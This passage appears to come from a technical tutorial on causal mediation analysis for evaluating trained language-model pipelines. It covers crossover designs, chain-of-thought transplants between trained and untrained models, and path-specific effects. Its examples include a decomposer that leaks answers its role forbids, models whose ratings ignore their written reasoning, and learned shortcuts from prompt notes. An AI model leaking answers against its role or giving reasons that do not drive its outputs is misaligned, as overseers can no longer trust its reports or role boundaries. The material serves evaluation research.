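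The interaction can suggest that the receiver has shifted towards memory, but it can't establish this. A reader that ignores its passages gains nothing from better ones, so a shift towards memory should make the new messages help the new reader less than the old one. This happens in the four-way example, where the new messages add 0.20 for the old receiver and only 0.10 for the new one. But a reader that had learned to find answers in poor passages would produce the same pattern without breaking its role, so telling the two apart requires a test of the role itself, such as the evidence swap.

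Separating leaks from proper help within the indirect effect requires splitting the message into features, as in the "#1" and "Nepal" example. If one feature feeds both kinds of path, a problem called the recanting witness can arise.

### Why people make the mixed combinations hard to measure

The definitions so far assume that all four scores are available, but in research on people, two of them are normally missing. Researchers see each person's outcome either with the treatment or without it, never both. The statistician Paul Holland called this limit "the fundamental problem of causal inference" (cited in Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges in Statistics*). A randomised trial can still estimate the total effect by comparing group averages, which correspond to 0.40 and 0.65 in the example.

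The mixed combinations are harder, because nobody in such a trial has the treatment together with the mediator value they would have had without it. In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) showed that when the mediator and outcome are both binary, a trial that randomises only the treatment cannot establish even the sign of the average indirect effect, because the range of possible values always includes zero.

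Researchers therefore need an assumption that makes the effect identifiable, meaning that they could calculate it from the kind of data they have if they had enough of it. The usual one is sequential ignorability. Among people with the same treatment and the same recorded background, the value of the mediator must be unrelated to how well each person would do at any given value, as if a lottery had set it. Within each background group, the missing averages then follow from a formula:

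average of Y(a, M(a′)) = sum over m of [average outcome of people with treatment a and mediator m] × [share of people with treatment a′ who have mediator m]

A recent trial of AI tutoring had to rely on this assumption. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 770 students from ten Taipei high schools who took a five-month Python course. All had the same lessons and chatbot. An algorithm chose practice problems to suit each student's progress for half of them, and the other half worked through a fixed sequence. On a written exam without digital devices, the group with tailored problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

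Chung and colleagues examined whether engagement explained the difference, using total time on the platform and total number of attempts as mediators. They estimated indirect effects of 0.185 standard deviations through time and 0.149 through attempts (a table in their supplement has 0.193 and 0.153). The direct effects were close to zero. In the table, the share of the gain that passed through engagement is 119% for time and 94% for attempts. The share for time has a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 511%, and it exceeds 100% because the estimated direct effect was slightly negative. The two shares overlap because making more attempts takes more time.

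The researchers could assign the problems but could not control how much effort students put in. A persistent student may spend longer on the platform and also do better in the exam for other reasons, and the analysis would wrongly attribute some of that better performance to engagement. Chung and colleagues adjusted for background, including earlier programming experience, school performance and stated motivation, but they do not treat the estimates as necessarily causal. In a sensitivity analysis, they recalculated the indirect effect for different values of ρ, the correlation between the parts of engagement and exam scores that the models leave unexplained. The effect falls to zero at a ρ of about 0.3, and they consider this robust to moderate confounding. This is only modestly reassuring, because persistence could plausibly produce a correlation of that size and the trial cannot rule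 that out.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which reports a trial of a science tutoring platform, has the same difficulty. Each additional question a student answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. The estimated benefit also grew when the analysis included only students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. The paper does not interpret either pattern as causal, because keener students may answer more questions.

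An evaluator could make the same mistake with pipeline logs by comparing runs in which the decomposer leaked with runs in which it did not. If the decomposer leaks mainly where the passage states the answer plainly, those questions were probably easier to begin with, and the comparison would exaggerate the leaks' contribution.

### Why randomising the mediator is not enough

Imai and colleagues point out that researchers can get even the sign of the indirect effect wrong when they estimate it from two experiments, one measuring the treatment's effect on the mediator and the other measuring the mediator's effect on the outcome. In the second experiment, researchers assign the mediator values because people would otherwise choose their own.

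Suppose training makes a decomposer add an extra sub-question on 60 of 100 questions, and each addition lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.1. On the other 40, an extra sub-question would raise the chance by 0.5, but the decomposer never adds one. Training therefore raises the rate of extra sub-questions by 0.6, and adding one to a randomly chosen question would raise accuracy by 0.14 on average. Multiplying these two numbers gives an estimated indirect effect of +0.084. The true effect is 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06, because the decomposer adds sub-questions only where they lower accuracy.

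The calculation fails because the message that the trained sender would write carries information about how the question responds to messages. The cross-world assumption rules this out:

Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), where a and a′ are different

The cross-world assumption is named for the two worlds it connects, one where the treatment happened and one where it did not. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no data on people, even from experiments, can test it, because nobody can be observed with and without the treatment at the same time.

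Robins and colleagues give a medical case in which the cross-world independence assumption fails. Ivermectin treats river blindness but sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages the eyes. In one hypothetical world there is no clinic, and people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug. In the other, researchers assign the drug at random, and a clinic offers treatment for the reaction. Nothing confounds the drug's effect on sight within either world. But people inclined to accept medical care would be more likely to buy the drug in the first world and to accept the clinic's treatment in the second, so their choice in one world is linked to their eyesight in the other. The controlled direct effect of having a clinic can still be calculated from studies of the two worlds, but the natural direct effect cannot without further assumptions.

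### The crossover design

Imai and colleagues propose an experiment that measures the mixed combinations without assuming cross-world independence. Each participant goes through two periods:

1. The researcher randomly assigns the participant to treatment or control, and records the mediator and the outcome.
2. The researcher switches the participant to the other condition, sets the mediator to the value recorded in the first period, and records the outcome again.

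For the pipeline in the four-way example, questions that begin with the old system score 0.40 in the first period and 0.55 in the second, when the new receiver gets the old message. Questions that begin with the new system score 0.65 in the first period and 0.60 in the second, when the old receiver gets the new message. The indirect effect is therefore 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 with the new receiver and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 with the old one.

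The design depends on two conditions. The first is consistency, meaning that a mediator value has the same effect whether the researcher imposes it or it arises naturally. The second is that neither the first treatment (carry-over) nor the passage of time affects the second outcome. Participants often violate the second condition, for example by using the first treatment as a reference point when they respond to the second. According to *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025), varying the order between participants solves this only if the carry-over is the same in both directions, so that it cancels out on average. Imai and colleagues found that without both conditions, the second period adds no information beyond the first.

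The Taipei researchers ran into this problem in a pilot study with 52 students. After the midterm exam, they switched the students between teaching arrangements to give everyone a fair chance at each. They analyzed only the data from before the switch, because students bring what they learned in the first half of a course to the second.

### What resetting a pipeline changes

A language model with fixed parameters carries nothing from one run to the next unless the software saves it. An evaluator can therefore engineer the no-carry-over condition by loading the saved parameters, clearing the model's context, and presenting the same question again. The evaluator also has to undo anything else the first run changed, such as an edited file or a new database entry, or the second run will start from a different state.

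With a proper reset, the evaluator can run all four combinations on every question. This removes the need for sequential ignorability, because the evaluator sets the message instead of comparing questions that happened to receive different ones. It also removes the need for the cross-world assumption, because both messages for the same question are on record. In the earlier example, the evaluator would see directly that the extra sub-questions appear where they do harm. If the models sample at random, the evaluator can use separate random draws for the sender and the receiver and average over several runs, so that chance variation in one is not correlated with chance variation in the other. The results still apply to only one pair of saved models, and a second training run could produce different messages and a different split between direct and indirect effects.

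The reset does not guarantee consistency. Moving a message by hand can change its formatting, its position or the label that marks who wrote it, and a receiver may react to any of these. A sham transplant can check for this. The evaluator passes the new sender's own messages to the new receiver through the transplant procedure and sees whether the score is still 0.65. If it falls to 0.61, the procedure itself lowers the score by 0.04. Even if the score holds, the transplant result can be hard to interpret, because the new receiver has adapted to the new sender's style and its 0.55 on old messages may partly reflect unfamiliar wording. The 0.55 would still correctly measure what happens when someone swaps the messages, but it would be a poor measure of how much useful information the old ones lacked. The same question arises in experiments that transplant reasoning between models.

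The recorded message must also include everything that passes from the sender to the receiver. Suppose the new sender leaves the answer in a shared notes file, and the evaluator replaces the sender's message but not the file. The new receiver may still score 0.65, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the whole gain was direct. In systems where every model reads all earlier outputs, the mediator is the whole shared record, not just the last message.

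The direct and indirect effects may also not show what training one role alone would achieve. Robins and colleagues propose dividing a treatment into separate components, each acting along its own route, so that a future experiment could give one without the other. In a pipeline, this would mean training only the sender or only the receiver. Cao and colleagues' setup allows this because each trainable component had its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that are trained while the original model stays fixed. ReMA does not, because its two agents share one model, so every update to one changes the other. An evaluator could still load the old model as one agent and the new model as the other to obtain all four scores, but those scores would not show the result of training a single role. Separate parameters do not fully solve this problem, because a receiver trained alongside an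 improving sender learns from different messages than one trained alongside a fixed sender.

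## Exchanging reasoning between the untrained and the trained model

An evaluator can treat a single language model that reasons before it answers as a two-stage pipeline. The first stage reads the question and writes a chain of reasoning, and the second reads the question and the chain and gives the answer. The chain is the message between them. For a question x, chain c and answer s, the model's probabilities split in the same way:

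P(c and s, given x) = P(c, given x) × P(s, given x and c)

The same parameters write the chain of reasoning and answer from it, but an evaluator can still have the untrained model write the chain and the trained model answer from it, or the reverse. Together with the cases where one model does both, this gives all four combinations of writer and answerer.

### A gain in judging image quality

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exchanged chains in this way on image quality assessment, where a model predicts the average rating that people gave an image. They trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, an open model that accepts images and text. "Score" training rewarded the model when its prediction was close enough to the human rating, and "rank" training rewarded it for putting pairs of images in the right order. Neither reward depended on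 the chain's statements about the image.

The results are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when the model orders the test images exactly as people do and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On KADID-10k, a collection of artificially distorted images, score training raised the 7B model's correlation from 0.601 to 0.893 and the 32B model's from 0.576 to 0.819.

Part of such a gain could come from steadier output, because a model that samples at random gives noisy ratings. Li and colleagues sampled each model 512 times per image. Even the best of an untrained model's 512 complete test runs scored below a typical single run of its trained counterpart. Averaging the untrained model's ratings for each image is a better test because it removes the noise directly. On images like those used in training, the averaged ratings still fell well short of the trained model. On other collections,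 they often matched or beat a single run of the trained model, so much of the gain there came from reduced noise.

Li and colleagues then compared three hypotheses. Under the first, the reasoning chain improves and the score follows from it. Under the second, the model gets better at predicting the score directly from the image, and it produces the chain only because the format requires one. Under the third, both routes improve.

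### The chain's share in two orders

The transplants on KADID-10k gave these correlations for score training:

| | Old model, old chains | New model, old chains | Old model, new chains | New model, new chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.601 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| 32B | 0.576 | 0.659 | 0.792 | 0.819 |

At 7B the gain is 0.292. Replacing the chains first adds 0.876 − 0.601 = 0.275, or 94% of the gain, while replacing them last adds 0.893 − 0.879 = 0.014, or 5%. Either change alone achieves nearly the whole gain, so whichever is made first accounts for nearly all of it. The interaction is −0.261, almost as large in magnitude as the gain.

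At 32B the gain is 0.243. The chains account for 0.216 of it (89%) when replaced first and 0.160 (66%) when replaced last, so the order matters much less.

The same calculation for all ten trained models and test sets gives:

| Training images | Test images | Model | Gain | Chains first | Chains last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KADID-10k | KADID-10k | Score 7B | 0.292 | 94% | 5% |
| KADID-10k | KADID-10k | Score 32B | 0.243 | 89% | 66% |
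| KADID-10k | KADID-10k | Rank 7B | 0.330 | 79% | 7% |
| KonIQ-10k | KonIQ-10k | Score 7B | 0.149 | 89% | 26% |
| KonIQ-10k | KonIQ-10k | Rank 7B | 0.160 | 66% | 6% |
| KonIQ-10k | KADID-10k | Score 7B | 0.138 | 80% | 15% |
| KonIQ-10k | KADID-10k | Rank 7B | 0.128 | 58% | 0% |
| KADID-10k | KonIQ-10k | Score 7B | 0.057 | 126% | 0% |
| KADID-10k | KonIQ-10k | Score 32B | 0.110 | 75% | 65% |
| KADID-10k | KonIQ-10k | Rank 7B | 0.064 | 111% | −6% |

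KonIQ-10k contains ordinary photographs with natural flaws. The 126% arises because the old 7B model did better with the new chains (0.833) than the new model did (0.818). The chains carried over to unfamiliar images better than the new way of scoring did.

Li and colleagues conclude that both routes improved, which fits the table, but the pattern on KADID-10k differs by model size. The new chains help the old model greatly at both sizes. With the old chains, the finished model loses almost nothing at 7B but about two-thirds of its gain at 32B. The evidence for this difference includes only one trained 32B model.

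The percentages also depend on the scale. An accuracy gain can be expressed as a number of questions fixed, but a rank correlation is computed over the whole test set, so "94%" is not the share of images that the chains fixed. Correlations are also compressed near 1. A common correction, the Fisher transformation, replaces a correlation r with ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). On that scale, the pattern remains, with the 7B shares on KADID-10k becoming 89% and 9%, and the 32B shares becoming 85% and 73%.

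### Swapped and emptied chains

Li and colleagues also gave each model a reasoning chain it had written for a different, randomly chosen image. The model's score should correlate with people's ratings of that other image if it depends on the chain, and with their ratings of the displayed image if it depends on the image itself.

| | Correlation with the image shown | Correlation with the other image |
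|---|---|---|
| Old 7B | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| New 7B (score) | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| Old 32B | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| New 32B (score) | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, both models followed the wrong reasoning chain almost completely. After training, the 7B model mostly followed the image, while the 32B model still followed the chain more than the image. The chain still had some influence on the trained 7B model. Its scores moved towards the other image's quality on 85% of images, compared with 71% before training, but the moves were usually too small to change the ordering much.

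Two further tests suggest that the old models did not need their chains. Replacing the chain with meaningless filler of the same length raised the old 7B model's correlation by 0.050, and shuffling the chain's words raised it by 0.019. A swap measures how far a misleading chain can pull the score, not how much the proper chain was helping.

This also changes how to interpret the 32B transplant. The new 32B model scored 0.819 with its own chains, 0.806 with filler and 0.659 with the old model's chains. Since the model did nearly as well with no chain content, most of the loss from switching to the old chains came from the harm they did. The 66% share is correct as a comparison between new and old chains, but it greatly overstates what the new chains add over having none. With filler in both versions, training still raised the 32B model's score from 0.593 to 0.806.

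In a last test, Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the human rating from the model's internal activations at the final token of the chain. The probe's estimates were more accurate after training. They then shifted those activations enough to move the probe's estimate by up to one point on a five-point scale. The correlation changed by at most 0.005, no more than after a random shift of the same size.

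They take this as further evidence that the score does not depend on the information in the chain. It is weaker evidence than the swaps, because adding half a point to every image's score would leave the order, and so the correlation, unchanged. The shift also changed only the last token of the chain, and the model can still use all the earlier ones.

These tests concern how the finished model uses its chain. Li and colleagues note that the tests do not show what part the chain played during training. A model might learn to judge images by writing about them and later no longer need to write.

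### A route is not yet a shortcut

If, for example, a company had promised customers a written justification for each rating, a model that went directly from image to score would not be doing its job. A 7B model that would give almost the same ratings after reading filler is not basing them on its written reasons.

Li and colleagues produced a less debatable shortcut by adding a line of text to the prompt. In one version, about 90% of highly rated training images came with a note saying the image was from a good source, and about 90% of poorly rated ones with a note saying it was from a bad source. A control model was trained on the same notes in random order. When the notes matched quality at test time, the model trained on matching notes reached a correlation of 0.881, against 0.823 for the control. When the notes were reversed, its correlation fell to −0.027, while the control's was 0.819.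 Even an arbitrary letter, A or B, gave a small advantage (0.843 against 0.818) that reversed in the same way. A note could affect the score through the reasoning chain or without it, so the chain's share of the gain, in either order, would not reveal this shortcut.

### What a transplanted chain supplies

A successful transplant also doesn't show whether the receiver copied the chain's answer or built on its reasoning. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models chains from stronger ones, adding a tenth of the chain at a time. When the receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on problems from AIME, the school mathematics competition, came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer. When they could carry on reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before that point. Whether the receivers mostly copied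 from the same chains or built on them therefore depended on whether they could reason further.

A third result came from multiple-choice knowledge questions, where receivers gave 64% of their first correct answers before the answer appeared in the chain, even when they had to answer immediately. This was partly because they had already learned the material. The old 7B image model's jump to 0.876 could similarly come from a good description of the image's defects or from an overall verdict that the model only converted into a number. A transplant cannot distinguish these two sources, and the difference matters in a pipeline where the sender must not give the answer.

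In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) exchanged single tokens instead of whole chains. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote the solution, but it had to use the trained model's most likely next token wherever that differed from its own, which happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.00% to 18.44%. The trained model scored 19.32%, so the exchange recovered about 90% of its gain.

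All of these solutions opened with "Alright", as the trained model's usually do. Forcing the untrained model to begin with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 56%, but this was measured with the opening already in place, and the researchers warn against reading such figures as independent contributions. The low percentage of borrowed tokens is also a poor measure of their effect, because every later token depends on them. The solutions grew from about 3,200 tokens to about 6,200, close to the trained model's length.

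### Causal importance and sufficiency

Transplants require two versions of a model. Other measures need only one, so researchers can follow them through training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define two. The causal importance of reasoning measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. The researchers cut the chain off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer, and record p_k, the probability it gives to the answer it eventually reached:

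causal importance = average over k = 1, …, T of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 after the full chain. With base-2 logarithms, each early cut contributes about 0.004 if the model already gave the answer 0.85 at the start, and about 0.53 if it gave only 0.1 until the final step.

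The sufficiency of reasoning measures whether the chain makes sense without the question. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without:

sufficiency = 1 if the two answers agree, 0 if they differ

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Some chains of thought no longer contained any real reasoning. For a small sudoku, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by following the rules, then gave its solution. A Llama model trained on another number puzzle ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

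These counts support the claim in the paper's title but not the broader claim that training generally weakens reliance on the chain, since most tasks showed no decline.

In the most informative part of their study, Yu and colleagues addressed the question Li and colleagues left open by training the same model on the same tasks but making it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models without reasoning finished slightly ahead, by an average of 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the models with reasoning finished ahead by 0.18. So on tasks where the trained model's answers did not depend on its chain of reasoning, the chain had not been necessary for training either.

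Causal importance can be high even when the reasoning is poor. When Yu and colleagues added it to the reward, it rose while accuracy stayed about the same. But one of the resulting chains, for a puzzle about rearranging a string of 0s and 1s, lists dozens of unexplained numbers and ends with "The answer is: 557." A chain can score well just by stating an answer in its last line, because the model cannot give that answer much probability until it appears. A leaked answer in a pipeline would look causally important for the same reason.

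### Does training strengthen reliance on the chain?

*Correlation or Causation*, by Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning on final answers strengthens the causal link from reasoning to answer. In one intervention they replaced the reasoning chain with a random one, and in the other they added a misleading hint to the instructions, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. They express each effect as a fraction of the largest possible drop in accuracy. For example, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiplication fell from 0.990 to 0.652 with a random chain, an effect of 0.338 ÷ 0.990 = 34%.

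A model has the ideal structure on a task if the random chain has a statistically significant effect and the hint does not. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems raised the number of tasks with this structure from one to four out of six, but the average effect of the chain fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The effect rose clearly on addition, barely changed on two tasks and fell on three. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it fell from 90% to 73%, but the model still gained the ideal structure because the effect of the hint dropped from 13% to zero.

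The model mainly improved at resisting misleading hints. That is valuable, but it is not the same as relying more on the reasoning chain. The hint test also leaves the question unchanged, so a model can pass it by working out the answer directly from the question.

The categories also depend on sample size. Before training, a hint effect of 3.8% on one logic task with 204 questions counted as absent, while an effect of 3.1% on another with 600 questions counted as present. Only the first task was therefore classed as having the ideal structure.

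The starting model also matters. Fu and colleagues also trained the base version of the same model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. In that model, the chain's effect did rise on four of the six tasks. The average went from 41% to 65%, and the effect on addition went from 5% to 98%. Yu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, started from models already trained to follow instructions, so they could not have seen this early increase.

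Differences between tasks explain another part of the disagreement. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. They suggest that a model's reliance on its reasoning grows where it cannot succeed without working through the steps. In their main experiments, this reliance grew reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

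Task difficulty has a similar effect in models that are not being trained. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that are easy for the model, 22.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 40.9% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. Human checks suggest that the last figure is too high, because automatic scoring marked some right answers wrong, but the ranking of the three benchmarks stayed the same. When the corrupted step contained the same kind of numerical error, the rate was 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. If training makes a task easy for the model, the model might therefore rely less on its reasoning chain even as the chain improves.

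The two measures can move in opposite directions. On competition maths, with models of the same family, Yu and colleagues found that causal importance rose, while Fu and colleagues found that the effect of a random chain fell. One possible reason is that cutting a chain short removes information, whereas a random chain supplies false information. A trained model that relies on its own steps but has learned to detect bad ones would score higher on the first test and lower on the second. The training data and problem difficulty also differed, and neither study applied both measures to the same trained model.

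Studies also disagree about distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Fu and colleagues rank them below models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer before and after reasoning on commonsense and analytical questions. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 25% for ordinary instruction-following models, so by this measure distilled models rely on their written reasoning most.

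Fu and colleagues' own results are partly consistent with this. In their three distilled models, the written reasoning had a significant effect in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, and the effect of the hint was usually what kept a task out of the ideal category. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that distilled models were susceptible to hints. When a misleading hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning often raised the model's confidence in the hinted answer step by step without acknowledging the hint.

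## When one message carries both help and the answer

Suppose training teaches a decomposer to read the passages more closely, and it now works out that Imperial, Texas is in Pecos County before it writes any sub-questions. Because it knows the missing fact is a county, it can ask "Which county is Imperial, Texas in?" instead of "Where is Imperial?", which a small solver might answer with "Texas". This is legitimate, since the decomposer's job is to write clear sub-questions. But it can also write "Pecos County" into the later sub-questions, which its role forbids. The closer reading then raises the score through both a legitimate path and a role-violating one, and both run through the same message.

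The following invented example has 100 questions and a solver that does not change during training. To "resolve the entity" means to work out the intermediate answer, such as Pecos County.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the decomposer resolves the entity | 40 | 80 |
| Questions where it also plants the name in its message | 10 | 60 |
| Questions the pipeline gets right | 36 | 68 |

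The solver answers 90% of questions correctly when the message contains the name. Without the name, it answers 50% correctly if the decomposer had resolved the entity, because the sub-questions are clearer, and 20% otherwise. After training, it correctly answers 54 of the 60 questions with a planted name, 10 of the 20 with clearer sub-questions but no name, and 4 of the remaining 20. The gain is 32 questions, and the evaluator wants to know how many of them came from planted names.

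### The effect along chosen paths

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the general recipe for a path-specific effect. Every variable behaves as if the cause were switched on along the chosen paths and still at its baseline value along all others. The evaluator can also start from the fully trained system and switch the chosen paths off to measure how much the system would lose without them.

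Let R(a) be the entity that version a of the decomposer resolves, where a is 0 before training and 1 after it. Let Q(a, r) be the wording that version a produces once it has resolved r, and N(a, r) the name it plants, if any. Y(q, n) is the number of questions the solver gets right with wording q and planted name n. Switching off every path that runs through a planted name gives

effect through planted names = Y(Q(1, R(1)), N(1, R(1))) − Y(Q(1, R(1)), N(0, R(0)))

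The first term is 68, the score after training. The second is the score in a nested counterfactual where the trained decomposer writes the sub-questions, but they contain only the names the untrained decomposer would have inserted, given what it had resolved.

### The recanting witness

The second term uses R twice, with its trained value for the wording and its untrained value for the name. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. A variable other than the cause meets their criterion when

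- a chosen path leads from the cause to the variable,
- a chosen path leads from the variable to the outcome, and
- a path outside the chosen set also leads from the variable to the outcome.

The resolved entity meets all three conditions, since it affects the score through the planted name and through the wording.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In their simplified model, it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness for this question because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers causes no difficulty, because in this model headaches affect survival only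 through painkillers.

With a recanting witness, the answer depends on how its two values are paired in each individual case. In the invented example, the old decomposer resolves 40 entities and the new one 80, but these totals do not show how many both resolve. The overlap could be 40, if the new decomposer resolves everything the old one did, or 20, if it lost 20 of those. If the new decomposer is equally likely to plant a name in any question where it has resolved one, the second term of the formula is 48 with the larger overlap and 49.5 with the smaller. The effect through planted names is therefore between 18.5 and 20 questions, or 58% to 63% of the gain.

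No experiment that runs only one version on each question can narrow this range. Avin and colleagues prove the general point by constructing two models that give the same results in every possible experiment. Switching the cause on changes the witness in every case in the first model and in only a third of cases in the second, yet the averages match. A path-specific outcome that has probability 1 in the first model has probability 5/6 in the second. Linear models are an exception, because each route adds a fixed amount to the outcome and the overlap makes no difference.

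An effect that can't be identified can still have narrow bounds, as it does here. The order of replacement matters more. Adding the new names to the old wording, instead of removing them from the trained system, gives an effect of 29 to 33.5 questions, or 91% to 105% of the gain.

### Feeding each route separately

In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) distinguish three kinds of intervention. A node intervention gives a variable one value for everything downstream. An edge intervention can give the variable a different value for each arrow leaving it. A path intervention can give it a different value for each complete path, even when two paths start with the same arrow.

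These interventions need progressively stronger assumptions. Researchers can calculate the result of a node intervention under assumptions that an ideal randomised trial could in principle test. Edge interventions also require the cross-world assumption, which is untestable. Even with that assumption, a path intervention is unidentifiable if it cannot be rewritten as an edge intervention. The effect through planted names requires such a path intervention, because the paths through the wording and through the name share the arrow from training to the resolved entity.

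But Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that researchers might be able to observe both responses for some units, such as logic gates in a digital circuit. A replayable pipeline can come close to allowing this. The evaluator runs both versions on the same question and records the entity each one resolves. The new version then writes the sub-questions from its own entity, while the old version supplies the name it would have inserted based on the entity it resolved. This produces the nested counterfactual directly, so the evaluator no longer has to guess the overlap.

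The procedure works only if the resolved entity appears somewhere the evaluator can read and change it, such as a written note. If it exists only in the model's internal activations, the evaluator has nothing obvious to feed into each route. The wording and the name must also come from steps that can take different inputs. A language model normally writes both together, with each word depending on the earlier ones, so the evaluator may have to splice the old name into the new text. This may produce a message that neither version would write, and the measured effect would then include the solver's reaction to the splice.

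Feeding a fixed value into one route, called an edge intervention, is easier. If the step that plants names receives a blank and the wording step still receives the entity, the pipeline in the example gets 44 questions right. Redaction approximates this by deleting names from the finished message. The edge intervention measures a different effect, though, because it also removes names that the decomposer would have planted without training.

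In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot with long-term memory whose replies went to two places: a program that updates the memory and a simulated user who writes the next question. They prepared 144 conversations of 15 turns each and replaced the chatbot's reply at turn 3 with either a correct reply or a nearly identical one that contained a single false statement. They ran four versions of every conversation, sending the false reply to both the program and the simulated user, to only one of them, or to neither. This let them calculate the interaction between the two routes.

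With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the chatbot, sending the error through both routes raised the share of ordinary replies containing it by 58.4 percentage points on the next turn, but by only 4.0 points twelve turns after it. The error lasted longer in the memory and in answers to direct questions about the false statement, where the memory route generally had the larger effect. The interaction between the routes was mostly negative or near zero, which Xiao and colleagues think may reflect overlap between them.

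Another experiment repaired each route before the third turn after the error, then measured how much more often the chatbot still repeated the error under direct questioning than in the clean conversations.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Dialogue and question | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The two separate reductions add up to 97.7%, almost the same as the reduction from the joint repair, so the routes hardly interacted at this stage. Changing the order of repair would therefore make little difference to the share credited to each.

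This design has no recanting witness because the two routes separate at the cause itself. Avin and colleagues prove that every identifiable path-specific effect can be rewritten so that all the blocked arrows start at the cause. The separation applies only to how the error enters. An error that enters through memory can change the user's later questions, and Xiao and colleagues count those consequences under memory. They also kept only conversations in which the false reply had reached the memory (125 of the 144 for the Qwen model), so their results show how long stored errors last, not how often the chatbot stores them.

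### Splitting the training into parts

An evaluator can also use separable effects within a single model, following Robins and colleagues' proposal to divide a treatment into components. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate this with smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. A nicotine patch gives a person a smoker's exposure to nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke.

For the decomposer, one part of training would improve how it resolves entities, and another would change how often it plants a name once it has resolved one. A developer could make this split real by having one model write the resolved entity in a note and another turn the note into sub-questions, each with its own trainable parameters. The evaluator could then combine the new reading ability with the old habit of planting names in only a quarter of resolved cases. In the example, this combination gets 52 questions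 right:

effect of the naming habit = Y(Q(1, R(1)), N(1, R(1))) − Y(Q(1, R(1)), N(0, R(1))) = 68 − 52 = 16

The resolved entity now has its trained value in both places, so it is no longer a recanting witness. There are now three ways to take away the trained decomposer's names, and they give three different shares:

| What replaces the trained decomposer's names | Questions right | Loss | Share of the gain |
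|---|---|---|---|
| Names the old version would have planted | 48 to 49.5 | 18.5 to 20 | 58% to 63% |
| Names the old habit would plant, given the new reading | 52 | 16 | 50% |
| No names | 44 | 24 | 75% |

The 50% figure best measures what training gained by making the decomposer less restrained. It excludes leaks that occur only because the decomposer resolves more entities, though a designer who forbids all planted names would count those too. If the old decomposer never plants a name, even when it has resolved the entity, all three rows give the same figure. This assumption would be only approximate for Cao and colleagues' pipeline, because their untrained decomposer already inserted gold entities in 14% of its sub-questions.

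Splitting the training also does not recover the first row of the table, because any part of training that improves the resolved entity improves it for both the wording and the names. Robins and colleagues prove that their approach and nested counterfactuals are closely linked except where there is a recanting witness. A practical difficulty is that the reward for planting names may have taught the decomposer to read more closely, in which case training the reading alone might not have produced the same ability. An evaluator can assemble the combination that scores 52, but a different training run would not necessarily produce it.

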